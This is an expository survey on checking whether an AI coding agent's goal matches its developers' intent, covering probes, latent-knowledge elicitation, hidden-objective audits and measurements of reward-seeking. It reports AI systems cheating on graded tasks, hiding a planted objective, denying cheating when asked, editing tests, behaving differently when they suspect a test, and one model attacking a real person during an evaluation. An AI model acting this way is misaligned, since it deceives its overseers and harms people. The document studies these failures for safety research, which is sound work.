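*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts how Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes in the middle layers could often read the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This is good evidence that a network can represent a correct answer separately from the answer it outputs. However, the researchers had created the separation and knew the correct answers. A similar experiment on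 intent could train a model to satisfy a reviewer with a known blind spot, then test whether a probe trained on cases outside the blind spot can still read the developers' wishes in cases inside it.

Later methods use consistency in more sophisticated ways. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label a whole dataset so that the labels don't contradict each other and the model can predict each label from all the rest. Fine-tuning on these labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones when the training set is small. But labels for what reviewers would approve could also meet both conditions.

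Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on less convenient data. The tests covered methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labelled examples and are then applied to hard ones. None was reliable. Each of the paper's three challenges has a counterpart in the search for intent.

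The first was a competing property that stands out more than truth. When the prompt for a maths problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points. On political statements, Canavan and colleagues asked for factual correctness, but every method except one kind of ensemble followed political leaning more closely. Nobody seems to have measured whether intent or approval stands out more in a coding agent. After long training against graders, approval could easily stand out more.

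The second challenge was that malicious examples were rare. Methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Guessing would score 0.5, and no method exceeded 0.75 except a probe trained on an easy, unrelated task of comparing numbers. That probe scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Edits that fool reviewers are also rare in ordinary data, which is another reason to plant them.

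For the third, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no factual answer. The methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the maths. A probe for intent might similarly give a confident answer to the rounding question, even though the developers have never settled it.

Combining several probes, or combining labelled and unlabelled data, helped somewhat but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also warn that these methods can fail without anyone noticing, because people want to use them on questions they can't answer themselves, where they have no correct answers to check against. Their tests didn't include models that deliberately interfere with the method.

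*MechELK* (2026) adds a stage that tries to verify whether what the method has found is latent knowledge, and it measures false alarms as well as successes. Its test sets include 1,200 factual questions for quirky models. Researchers can score a method on such questions because the answers are known. For developer intent, people would have to supply the answers, and would have to do so for cases in which reviewers are wrong.

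### What a solution to ELK would provide

If somebody solved narrow ELK, the developers could ask the model whether an edit changes the output for any customer and whether it interferes with the timer, and trust the answers. They would still have to judge the edit by their own wishes. In the formula, b would equal f for every fact they asked about, so approval and intent would agree wherever their wishes were clear. Those judgements would make excellent labels for finding the intent concept.

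For larger decisions, people may not know what they want or may not understand the consequences. Christiano and colleagues suggest handling this with indirect normativity, which defines a goal by a process for working out what is good instead of by a description of the good. Their version has these steps:

1. A person uses ELK to compare possible versions of themselves a day from now. Have they eaten? Are they safe? Has anybody interfered with them?
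2. The person chooses the version whose judgement they would most trust to make the next choice.
3. The AI predicts whom that version would choose in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI rates its possible actions by how much the last person in the chain would like the results.

Christiano and colleagues think narrow ELK might be enough because each choice depends only on fairly ordinary facts. They argue that if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong. The AI can also keep people safe, preserve their options and let them decide later, so it doesn't have to predict the final verdict in detail.

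Christiano and colleagues don't claim that the chain is certain to lead somewhere good, since small errors could build up over many steps. But people already rely on their future selves in much the same way. Subtle manipulation is a harder problem. An advertisement might gradually convince somebody to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in the chain would look wrong, so narrow ELK wouldn't flag it. They hope to detect such manipulation by comparing many possible futures that look equally good beforehand, because in most of them the person wouldn't come to value paperclips.

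A coding agent would need a much shorter chain, perhaps just the developers after they had spent a day examining the edit and getting truthful answers to their questions. The agent could also ask when a case is unclear. An intent concept would then only have to be right about clear cases and recognise unclear ones, although Canavan and colleagues' third result suggests that current methods are poor at recognising unclear cases.

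Developers would still need the check. Indirect normativity would address the outer alignment problem by giving them a reward they would be happy for an AI to maximise. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on a perfect reward could still be deceptively aligned. Asking the model about its goal wouldn't settle whether it is, because narrow ELK covers facts about the outside world but not what the AI is trying to do.

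They expect the techniques that solve ELK to help with deception, since both problems require training to prefer an honest model over another model with the same loss. If those techniques worked well enough to guarantee the model's goal, developers would not need the check. Otherwise, a solution to ELK would make the standard much more trustworthy, but developers would still have to find the model's goal and compare it with that standard.

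## Locating the goal to be checked

To compare a goal with the intent concept, developers need to find something in the model that ranks possible results and whose ranking decides what the model does. In the coding agent, this might be a component that scores each possible edit. It isn't clear that today's language models contain anything that ranks results this way. They might instead choose actions through a huge number of learned habits, none of which represents a goal.

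### A search with a target, or many heuristics

In an argument with John Wentworth in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah gave two reasons for doubting that the systems that matter will contain a general search that accepts different targets. The first is that this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and the arguments for it seemed weak to him. The second is that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work of finding a good plan happens in whatever produced those plans.

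This matters for the check as well as for retargeting. Suppose the coding agent considers ten edits and picks the one it expects to be fastest on customers' inputs, as the developers intend. If training has taught it to think only of edits that look good to the grader, the edit it picks will still be one of those. Developers who examined only the component that ranks the edits would find that its goal matches the agent's concept of what they intend, and would miss how training had limited the edits it considers.

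Wentworth replied that search and heuristics are not opposites. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, uses a heuristic to estimate how far each position is from the destination and explores the promising ones first. A program can generate such heuristics by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which helps find a route between any two points. This heuristic depends on the environment but not on the particular goal, so a general search could use it with many targets.

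Shah then distinguished two designs that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the whole AI is a search with a single fixed goal. The goal would be easy to define, but Shah saw no reason for training to keep such a search general when it could build in shortcuts for that one goal. In the other, the AI repeatedly chooses a subgoal, passes it to a search subroutine and carries out the resulting plan. Wentworth meant something like the second. This surprised Shah, because it wasn't clear what such a system's mesa-objective would be if a part outside the search kept deciding what to search for.

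Wentworth answered that a search often solves a problem by calling itself on smaller problems, and that developers would retarget only the "outermost call". The coding agent's outermost call might be to make the program fast, while the calls inside it might be to find the slowest function and rewrite its main loop. A tool that read the target active at a given moment would usually find one of these inner targets. The developers would learn little from it, because an agent whose goal was a high score would also look for the slowest function. They would have to trace the calls back to the outermost one.

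Shah accepted that a trained model could have this design, but he expected real systems to be tuned mainly to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. Wentworth had said something similar about people, who in his view mostly act "out of cache" and may not know what to aim their search at. If models are like this, the coding agent may have an outermost target on some tasks and none on others. Shah thought weak interpretability tools could still be useful in a debate between AIs, but they would not be enough to identify an outermost call.

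### A learned planner in a puzzle game

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a planning process inside a small network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed a planning method into it.

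Its activations include 96 grids, called channels, that correspond to the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them store planned routes. A high activation on one square of a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can replace them. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 route channels at each step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

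The network's goal is partly in its activations and partly in its weights. Some channels mark the target squares on the current board, but the tendency to send boxes to those squares is in the weights, which start routes at boxes and targets. The activations can show where the network is sending each box, but learning why requires studying the weights.

This shows that training can produce a planner and that people can find it, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The Sokoban network has only one task, and researchers could label many of its channels by looking at them because its activations are laid out like the board, while a language model's activations have no such layout.

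### Looking for information about the target

Another approach, called objective detection, doesn't require the model to contain a search. Its proponents define an objective as the criterion that an agent's internal mechanism uses to select actions that lead to its target outcome. The mechanism could be a search, a set of heuristics or a mixture. In every case, it needs some information about the target to distinguish actions that lead there from actions that don't. Developers could therefore look for this information in the part of the model that selects actions.

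A thermostat is the simplest example. It turns on the heating when the temperature T is below a target T* and the cooling when T is above it. A small neural network could do this by storing T* as a constant and computing T* − T and T − T*. But if someone doubled every number in the first layer and halved those in the next, the network would behave the same and the stored constant would be 2T*. Developers therefore have to know how the network uses the constant before they can read the target from it. In an agent that plans, the criterion might be a function that scores imagined outcomes. Developers would have to isolate this function and then work out which outcomes it scores highest.

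Researchers tried a simple version of objective detection on networks that guide a mouse through mazes. One network had learned to reach a piece of cheese, another had learned to reach the top-right corner, and a third had random weights. In the middle and later layers, probes read the cheese's location better from the first network than from the other two. The researchers then added a red gem, which was irrelevant to reaching the cheese. The cheese-seeking network's later layers carried information about the cheese and the mouse, but hardly more about the gem than a random network did.

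Information that is still present in the later layers is therefore a clue to what an agent is pursuing. But the mouse's own position was still present there too, because the network needs it to choose a path. The researchers knew of no property that distinguishes an objective from the other information the choice depends on. They also couldn't locate the mechanism that selects actions, so they assumed it was in the middle or later layers. If a probe found the grader represented in the coding agent's later layers, the developers still wouldn't know whether a high score was the agent's goal or just something it took into account.

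### Why a model's own goal is hard to evoke

Developers can evoke the intent concept by showing the model a request and recording its activations, which they can label because they wrote the request. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that this doesn't work for the model's own intentions, and called this the first-person problem. A story about an agent that games a timer will evoke the concept of such an agent, even in a model that would never do it. If developers ask the model what it wants, they may evoke only its usual description of itself.

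The developers could record the coding agent's activations while it was pursuing its goal, but they would have to know the goal to label the recording. They could get labelled recordings by instructing the agent to pursue various goals. However, a probe trained on those recordings might recognise only goals that come from instructions, and the developers are worried about goals that come from training.

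### A language model in a maze

Experiments on language models have so far mostly used goals that the researchers supplied. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B mazes written as text and told it to reach a goal square, one step at a time. They trained probes to predict what each square contained from the model's activations. A small neural network used as a probe was right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 mazes its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural network's best guess at the goal's location was on average less than two steps away, even on 15-by-15 mazes.

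The activations also contained part of a plan. After the model had reasoned about its move, a decoder could predict that move from the activations 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, it could predict the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. The probe's accuracy on the map, however, fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. It is therefore better to look for the goal before the reasoning and for the next action after it.

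A probe that finds the goal square shows that the model represents the square's location, but the model would also represent it if it were heading somewhere else. Arghal and colleagues found signs of a second influence on the model's moves when they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. In mazes with two equally short routes, only one of them containing the key, the model picked it up 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Locating the goal square in the activations would not have revealed the key's influence.

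A bad move doesn't necessarily mean the model has a different goal. Arghal and colleagues decoded a model's map of the maze from its activations, then checked its suboptimal moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of these moves would have been optimal if the map had been correct, so many of the model's failures may have come from errors in its map.

In a follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to infer what the model valued. They used 3,194 decisions from a maze with a locked door and a useful key. They gave each state s a value g(s), calculated as a weighted sum of the activations recorded in that state, and assumed that the model prefers moves that lead to more valuable states:

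probability of move a in state s ∝ exp(g(state reached from s by a)).

They then chose the weights that best fitted the model's actual moves. A successful fit would be close to what is needed for the check, because g would rank outcomes in terms of the model's own activations. But on held-out states, the fitted formula predicted the model's move only 29.2% of the time using activations from before the reasoning and 45.2% using activations from after it. The same method worked much better on the moves of an optimal planner. The model's choices may not follow stable values of this kind, or its values may be too complicated for the formula. Even a perfect fit might not identify the model's values, because different values can predict the same moves, as in the maze with red doors.

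Neither Arghal and colleagues nor Okcu and colleagues showed that the representations they could read were driving the model's choices. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations, the model's moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once and at particular places in the text. Okcu and colleagues redirected the model's choice by inserting reasoning from a different decision, but editing its activations gave them little control.

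They also forced the model to choose at many points during its reasoning, to see when its preference settled. It typically settled about halfway through. When the model later stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Developers who searched for the goal only where the agent writes down its decision could therefore miss the computation that produced it.

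### An audit for a planted objective

A real audit would have to find a goal that nobody has described to the auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could do this (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They planted a goal in a model so that they would have clear criteria for judging the auditors' answers (Anthropic, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

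The planted goal concerned reward models, which are AIs trained to imitate human ratings and used to score other models in training. Marks and colleagues first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and not to reveal its reasons. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors described in a prompt. It had learned to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users didn't want this. A model like this should have an accurate intent concept and a goal that differs from it, so the check ought to report a mismatch.

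Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Some used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features. People interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Others wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue it. For example, the beginning could be a private note about what the model should remember not to mention.

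| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prewritten openings | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prewritten openings, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | Over 70 |

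One researcher on the first team made the discovery alone in 90 minutes by checking which features were active when the model read "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." One feature also responded to text about reward-model errors, and it led the researcher to the invented documents. This method seems to avoid the first-person problem, since the researcher gave the model a description of itself and observed which features became active. But Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning also turned up the documents, without using the audited model.

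The sparse autoencoder had a clearer advantage when researchers started from examples of the odd behaviour. Searching with a chocolate omelette recipe finds more recipes, whereas some of the features active while the model writes such a recipe are about reward-model errors. Anthropic reports that switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. The effects were sometimes hard to interpret, because for some errors, strengthening the relevant features made the behaviour less likely.

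The three successful teams discovered the model's knowledge of the errors. The model already had this knowledge after training on the documents, when it exploited the errors about as rarely as the original model did, so a feature for the errors might have been just as visible then. The evidence that exploiting them had become a goal was the model's later training and its behaviour on errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Marks and colleagues define an objective by behaviour. A model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones, whether or not it represents the objective internally.

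The trainers accepted an answer if it attributed the behaviour to known reward-model errors and listed more than 90% of them. Developers auditing an ordinary coding agent would have no known answer to check theirs against. They also couldn't expect the agent's training data to include a few documents explaining its goal.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted goals may also be easier to find because of how researchers plant them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 random texts through each model before and after its fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, translating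 this difference into words or using it for steering produced text about baking or investments.

An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models and most of the details for 30%. An agent that could only talk to the models managed 39% and 1%, even with ten times as many questions.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the trace. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. In one model, a tenth as much unrelated text was enough, although that model also learned the false facts less well.

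A coding agent's training probably falls between these extremes, since its tasks are all about programming but vary widely. Minder and colleagues found fainter traces after training on a moderately broad field. They did not examine the model in Anthropic's audit, but that model's trainers also taught it about reward models in a separate stage with a narrow subject. The audit's success rate may therefore overstate how well the same tools would find a goal that arose on its own.

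### Whether there is a definite goal to find

Even with better tools, developers might be unsure what to call the model's goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, start from the usual explanation of behaviour, in which beliefs and desires together produce actions. Anyone who knows two of the three can often work out the third. We can be fairly confident that most animals want food and safety, so we can infer their beliefs from what they do. With language models, we are often unsure about both beliefs and desires. If the coding agent makes an edit that corrupts a few names, it may not care about the names or may not have noticed the problem.

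Some behaviour may have no goal behind it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make her believe anything. Similarly, a coding agent could write special code for test inputs because training rewarded such edits, without representing the score.

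A goal may also be real but imprecise. Suppose someone says they left their keycard at home. We could describe them as believing that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the bedroom. Several such descriptions would predict the same behaviour, and Smith and colleagues suspect there may be no further fact about which is correct. Similarly, an agent that pursues a fast program may have no definite preference about rounding, in which case its goal neither matches nor contradicts what the developers want about it.

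The goal may also be precise without having a representation of its own. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, even though nothing in the program represents that tactic, because its search finds each instance separately. Similarly, the coding agent might favour the grader's preferences very consistently without any feature or direction that represents doing so.

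These arguments don't show that models have no goals. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief or desire to the extent that assuming it has one helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a coding agent could have a goal even if no interpretability tool could find it in one place.

### Checking dispositions instead

If developers can't find a single goal, they can still check a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in particular circumstances and what information its choices depend on. Smith and colleagues recommend putting the model in closely related situations and changing what it believes. They compare this to testing a dog that whines to be let out when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

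The developers could give the coding agent the same slow program several times and vary one thing, such as whether it can read the grader's code or whether the test inputs resemble those from customers. Each time, they would make it choose between two edits, much as Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose a move. They could also suppress the agent's representation of the grader and see whether the choice changed. They would then compare these choices, instead of the goal itself, with the intent concept.

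Suppose the agent's choices agreed with the intent concept in 188 of 200 situations, and in the other 12 it could read the grader's code. The developers wouldn't know whether the agent had a general goal of scoring highly, but they would know which situations to investigate and might hide the code in the meantime. This kind of check would also cover motivations about actions rather than results.

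The main weakness of a list of dispositions is that it supports few predictions about new situations. Developers who knew that the agent's goal was a high score could predict that it might try to change the grader as soon as it had permission. They might not be able to predict this from two hundred of its choices between ordinary edits.

The agent might also behave differently because it recognised the situations as tests. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from a benchmark for dishonesty, one of which cast the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. When they asked who had most likely written such prompts, a common answer was an AI safety researcher. Developers of a coding agent can at least avoid stories like this by building test situations from the programs it already works on.

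## Comparing the goal with the concept

Suppose the developers have found a direction in the coding agent's activations that seems to represent what they want, and a component that seems to rank possible edits. They could compare the two as patterns of numbers, or compare the choices each implies in many situations. They could also change what the agent believes people want and see whether its edits change. Researchers have made the most progress with this last method, partly because it doesn't require finding the goal first.

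### Similarity of directions

If the intent concept and the ranking component each correspond to a direction in activation space, the simplest comparison is the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With 4,096 activations, two random directions nearly always have a similarity between −0.05 and 0.05. Even a similarity of 0.3 would therefore be good evidence that the goal and the concept have something in common.

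The goal and the intent concept can have a high similarity and still disagree. Suppose the agent represents speed, correctness on rare inputs and success on the tests as three perpendicular directions. Its intent concept is mostly speed plus some correctness, with weights of 0.95 and 0.31. Its goal is mostly speed plus some success on the tests, with the same weights. The similarity is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. Yet if two edits are equally fast, the one that handles rare inputs better scores higher on the concept, while the one that does better on the tests scores higher on the goal.

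The measure can also miss perfect agreement. Suppose two of the agent's activations are equal on every program the developers try. If the concept depends only on one of these activations and the goal only on the other, their directions are at right angles, but they give every edit the same score. The angle therefore means little unless the developers know which patterns of activations occur in practice. Directions from different layers are even harder to compare, because a later layer may encode the same information differently.

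Researchers can already read some of the information this comparison would need. According to Højmark and colleagues, an Anthropic monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. But a model can be aware of a grader without aiming to please it, so developers would still need to find the direction along which the model ranks its options.

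### Agreement over scenarios

Developers can avoid the problem of coordinates by comparing choices. In each scenario, they give the agent a slow program and two possible edits, then separately read which edit the goal component scores higher and which the intent concept scores higher. If both score the same edit higher in every scenario, it doesn't matter whether their directions look alike.

Suppose there are 200 scenarios. In 160 of them, the edit that the developers want is also the one that reviewers would approve. In the other 40, the developers have planted a fault that reviewers miss, so intent and approval favour different edits. The results might be these:

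| Scenarios | Number | Goal agrees with intent concept | Goal agrees with approval concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and approval favour the same edit | 160 | 160 (100%) | 160 (100%) |
| Intent and approval favour different edits | 40 | 10 (25%) | 30 (75%) |
| All | 200 | 170 (85%) | 190 (95%) |

The 160 ordinary scenarios can't distinguish an agent that pursues what developers want from one that pursues approval. In the 40 scenarios that can, the goal agrees with the intent concept only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%, but even at 40% the goal would match approval more often than intent. Developers who saw only the 85% agreement might miss this and conclude that the goal was right and the tool slightly noisy.

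The overall agreement rate depends heavily on how the developers choose scenarios. If they had taken 200 from the agent's ordinary work, intent and approval would have differed in perhaps only four. The same agent would then have agreed with the intent concept in about 197 cases, or 98.5%.

Even a well-chosen set covers only the differences someone thought to include. The developers can plant faults that fool their reviewers, but only kinds of fault that have occurred to them. They should also include edits the agent proposed itself, since its habits may limit what it considers.

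Choices between two edits also don't show how strongly the agent prefers one to the other. The agent and its developers might both rank a fast, correct program first, a slow, correct one second, and a fast one that corrupts files last. They could still disagree about how much risk of corruption a given speed-up is worth. To find out, the developers would need scenarios that offer a choice between, for example, a guaranteed 10% speed-up and a 20% speed-up with a small chance of corrupting files.

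### What o3 said and what it did

Without a tool that can read an agent's goal, developers can compare what the agent does with what it says people want. In METR's experiments, for example, o3 said all 10 times that its plan for the kernel went against the user's intention, and it cheated in 14 of 20 runs on a task presented as real scientific research. METR does not report both figures for the same task, so they don't show how often o3 knowingly cheated.

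o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one large collection of tasks, but in every run on one task from another collection. METR suggests cheating was more common in the second collection partly because the model could see the whole scoring function there. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one comparable case of cheating among them. This makes it less likely that unclear instructions explain o3's behaviour.

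These experiments compare two kinds of behaviour, a plan and an answer. o3 answered after it had produced the plan, and only because METR asked. The answer shows that o3 could work out what the user wanted, but not that it had done so while planning.

The plan doesn't identify o3's goal either. o3 might have been pursuing a high score, or repeating a method that had worked in training. METR points out that its tests probably resemble the environments where models learn to get high scores more than those where they learn to follow instructions. If so, o3 may have learned to behave differently in the two settings without having one goal that explains both behaviours. Kwon found that a small model represented a sender's wish but often didn't honour it, which leaves the same question open.

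### Replays of a security incident

A more detailed comparison followed an incident in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). During a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They started from the model's own summary of its work and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, stating, for example, that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model continue its task from each version of the summary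 or asked it a direct question.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 called the attack harmful and out of scope more than half the time. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in each of 25 replays. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The main comparison covered seven models, with 225 replays of each. All except Mythos 5 consistently answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in situations where they gave that answer, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The result depended partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

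A model may also fail to apply a concept it has. When models continued the attack, they reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the remaining runs, they may not have considered the question they answered correctly when asked. This would be a different fault from considering the harm and proceeding anyway, although the actions would look the same.

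The researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each step of its work. As it went on, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Its reasons were often invalid. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found pointed towards the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They think this was probably a form of motivated reasoning, in which the usefulness of a conclusion influences whether the model reaches it.

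Working on a task may change what the model represents as acceptable, which would affect any comparison with the intent concept. Suppose developers read the coding agent's concept while it answers a direct question, and its goal while it edits a program. They might find a mismatch that would disappear if they read both during the editing, because the agent's own reasoning had by then led it to represent the goal as acceptable to the developers. They should therefore read the concept in both settings, and if the two readings differ, the concept is not a stable standard.

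Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. In a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues examined why models stopped short of an attack. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

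### Cheating in late 2026

The best current models seldom cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, listed how often each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. In one case counted as cheating, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

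These rates can't be compared directly with METR's figures for o3, because the tasks are different. A low rate may mean that the model wants what its developers want, or that it has learned which shortcuts a grader would catch. METR warned in 2025 that penalising detectable cheating might produce subtler cheating. It argued that developers would need to look more carefully if blatant cases disappeared.

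Asking a model may not settle whether its goal matches its concept of what developers intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Changing what a model believes

If a model behaves well only because it thinks a grader rewards good behaviour, it should behave differently once it believes the grader rewards something else. The easiest way to test this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a late snapshot of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model returned 4.

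A capable model may not believe what the prompt says about a grader, or may recognise that it is being tested. In some of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model sided with the user because it thought the real graders wanted it to. They therefore taught models the preferences by fine-tuning them on invented news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents. Each set of about 4,600 documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

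Most of the experiments concerned three harmless choices of programming style: whether to build a Python list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors gracefully or let the program stop. None of these choices has a correct answer, so a model has little reason to prefer one option except habit or somebody's wishes.

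In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught a model only one party's preference at a time. This failed even on models they had trained to please a particular party. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership supported the law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to please its users might adopt a grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them.

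The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants some feature f and the developers want the opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

The comparison is the rate of f when the grader wants f and the developers don't, minus the rate of f when the developers want f and the grader doesn't.

In the promise-breaking test, f is breaking the promise in order to finish the task. The gap is 87 − 9 = 78 percentage points for the late snapshot of o3 and 40 − 24 = 16 points for the early one.

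A gap in percentage points can understate a change when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. Højmark and colleagues therefore also compared odds. A rise from 50% to 60% increases the odds from 1 to 1.5. A rise from 90% to 98% is smaller in percentage points but increases the odds from 9 to 49. They took the natural logarithm of the odds for each copy and subtracted one logarithm from the other. By this measure, the two rises are about 0.4 and 1.7.

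### The grader gap during training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four snapshots of o3. They used four parties, which form six pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. With three style choices per pair and two directions for each, they fine-tuned 36 models per snapshot. They then tested each model on 14 coding evaluations, with about 300 samples per evaluation.

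Averaged over those evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshot to the late one, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or the law. The estimated probability of a real increase was almost exactly 1 in all three cases. Gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, so later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

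The trend was strong on short Python problems and on the promise-breaking task, but weaker and mixed on two other evaluations that Højmark and colleagues examined closely. They also considered whether the later snapshots had absorbed the documents better, or remembered them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explanation adequately accounted for the results. Still, all four snapshots came from a single training run.

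In the honesty test, teaching the late snapshot that the grader rewarded completion barely changed its rate of promise-breaking, while teaching it the opposite lowered the rate sharply, to 9%. This would be expected if the snapshot already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they made the model think about honesty more. A second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

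Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing tests on their code, and they had learned to edit the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

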